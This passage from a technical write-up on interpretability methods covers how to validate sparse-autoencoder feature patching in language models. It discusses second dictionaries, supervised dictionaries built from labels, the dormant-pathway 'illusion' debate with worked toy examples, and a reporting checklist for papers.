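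In the worse SAE, three of the 18 features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.9 never fired for their concepts. The audit's headline figure of 77% comes from an earlier run and includes every closest match, whether or not it passed the threshold.

### A second dictionary

An effect may depend on the particular set of features that one training run produced. To test for this, the experimenter repeats the analysis with a dictionary that has a different random seed, width or design. The experimenter should choose the new features by the original procedure, not by matching them to the old ones, because features that match in direction often differ in their effects.

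The raw-activation effect of 4.0 doesn't depend on any dictionary, so both analyses can be compared against it. Suppose that patching all the features of the second dictionary has an effect of 3.0, and patching its best five has an effect of 1.3. The five now account for 33% of the raw-activation effect, close to the original 30%. Their share of the feature part falls from 50% to 43%, even though their own effect is slightly larger. Dividing by the feature part can therefore make a similar result look worse with a better dictionary.

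An effect of 0.2 from the second set of five would suggest that the original result depended on the dictionary. Agreement would not rule this out, because two dictionaries trained in the same way can share a fault. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* describes SAEs that split one binary distinction into ten or more features with no clear meaning. SAEs trained with other seeds or on other data produced similar features more often than chance would predict.

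### Dictionaries built from labels

The last control is to test the causal claim without the trained dictionary. In discussing systems that describe activations in English, Šekrst and Geld argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from its description shows only that the description identifies it, not that it explains what the activation does. The same applies to a list of dictionary features, so some of the evidence should come from a method that doesn't use them.

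One option is a supervised dictionary, which the researchers behind *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* built for the Mary-and-John task. They described each prompt by three attributes: the name of the recipient, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The feature for an attribute value v is an average over labeled prompts:

u_v = mean activation when the attribute equals v − mean activation over all prompts

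The reconstruction is the overall mean plus three of these features. To change an attribute, the researchers subtract the old feature from the real activation x and add the new one, giving x − u_old + u_new. This keeps the reconstruction error.

Swapping one supervised feature for another gave the same prediction as a full swap of the activations more than 80% of the time. For the repeated name, this agreement is weak evidence, because the unedited model often made the same prediction too. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient, but they needed more features. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more features and did only about as well as task-trained SAEs whose feature directions stayed frozen at random values.

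The information was therefore available in a simple form that the SAEs had not isolated. These were small SAEs from early 2024, and the researchers had not tuned them exhaustively, so the comparison is weak evidence about current dictionaries, though the method still applies to them.

The supervised features also revealed a cause that the SAEs missed. One attention head used both the recipient's name and the repeated name, and ablating either changed the logit difference by about 0.5. The SAEs learned many features for individual recipients but few for the repeated names, whose supervised features were slightly shorter. When the researchers subtracted part of the recipient features from the activations, SAEs trained on the result found more of the repeated names. An experimenter relying on the original SAEs would have found only one of the two equally important causes.

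For the verb example, the experimenter would average the activations for singular and plural subjects over other sentences and swap one average for the other. If this raised m by 3.4, a single direction would account for most of the effect, and the five features would capture about a third of that direction's effect. A small effect would be harder to interpret, because averaging can remove the parts of a representation that vary from sentence to sentence.

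Supervised dictionaries need labels, and the attributes a person chooses to label may not be the ones the network uses. The researchers acknowledge that several sets of attributes could fit equally well. They tested only one task in one model.

### Patches that switch on a dormant pathway

Some experimenters train a direction to have the largest possible effect when patched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching such a direction can change the network's output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

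One toy network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, where h₂ and h₃ are the second and third entries. The output always equals x and comes entirely from the third entry. The first entry is disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it can affect the output but is zero for every input.

We can patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant entries. The activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part along v is (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the full effect of changing the input from 1 to 5, even though it leaves the third entry unchanged.

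This can happen in a dictionary with no reconstruction error at all. For positive x, two features along (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 2) reconstruct every activation in this network exactly:

(x, 0, x) = ½x (1, 1, 0) + ½x (1, −1, 2)

Patching the first feature from 1 to 5 adds (2, 2, 0) and changes the output to 5. Patching the second adds (2, −2, 4) and leaves the output at 1. A researcher would therefore credit the whole effect to the first feature, even though it is zero in the entry that carries the signal. A sparsity penalty would favor a single feature along (1, 0, 1) here, but the example shows why correcting for reconstruction error can't remove the problem.

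Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They trained one direction in the 3,072 hidden activations of an MLP at layer 8, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP's output has 768 entries, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions are disconnected. The residual stream has no fully disconnected directions, so they removed the part of the direction that isn't read by the three attention heads most responsible for copying the name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the network's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the two names are equally likely on average.

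| What the researchers patched | MLP hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passes both tests fairly well. When the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, it still had a direction with an even stronger effect. This is strong evidence that a patch can succeed even if the MLP has learned nothing about the task.

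Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that useful directions will often have a disconnected part, and that the test can reject a good direction. In the toy network, raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the direction of h₃ is partly disconnected. When they remove that part and patch from 5 into 1, the output is only 1.8.

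The output of 1.8 depends on not rescaling what remains to length one. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both this direction and the misleading one. The test therefore fails to separate the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's broader point.

Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch changed the network's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this job, so one of them can matter without changing the answer. The two groups' results agree on the location. Wu and colleagues' own search succeeded in about 4% of cases in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. The groups still disagree about whether an effect like the MLP's is an illusion or evidence of latent structure.

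Tanyel and Ayvaz measure how much of a patch's effect the network itself produces by comparing it with a patch of the whole activation at the same site. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Suppose two activations differ by (1, 0) and the output depends only on the second entry. Patching the whole difference has no effect, but patching along the diagonal between the two axes has an effect of 0.5.

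In one study, directions trained to favor the other input's answer had, at most sites, larger effects than patching the whole activation. Training them to match the whole patch's effect instead, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess. Choosing dictionary features by the size of their effects could introduce a similar bias, though the study didn't test this. So if patching five features gives an effect of 5.0 and patching the raw activation gives 4.0, the larger effect would be a reason for suspicion rather than stronger evidence.

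Comparing with the raw activation doesn't catch every case. The toy network outputs 5 under both patches, but checking its internal activations reveals the problem, because the patched h₂ is 2 and every real input makes it 0. In a real network, the experimenter can compare later attention heads and MLPs in the patched run with the same components in the plural run. Makelov and colleagues recommend this kind of further validation. They also recommend patching the residual stream, where an earlier component is less likely to bypass the patched activation.

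### What a paper should report

- The dictionary, layer, token positions and prompts, how the researchers chose the features, and whether they measured the effects on separate prompts.
- The KL divergence and the rise in loss from splicing in the unedited reconstruction, and the output measure on both inputs before and after splicing.
- The effect of the edit with the error kept and with it deleted.
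- The effects of patching the raw activation, all the features and the error alone, and the interaction, in the units of the output measure.
- The chosen features' effect as a share of the raw-activation effect. A share of the feature part should appear only beside it.
- The range of effects from random features and directions of matched size.
- Ablation specificity, with the size of the target's drop, the other outputs in the comparison, and how often the feature fires when its concept is present.
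- Results from a second dictionary, with features chosen again from scratch.
- The effect of a direction computed from labels, or another test that doesn't use the trained dictionary.
- Separate results for prompts the network gets right and wrong.
- Whether later components in the patched run behave as they do on the input that supplied the patch.
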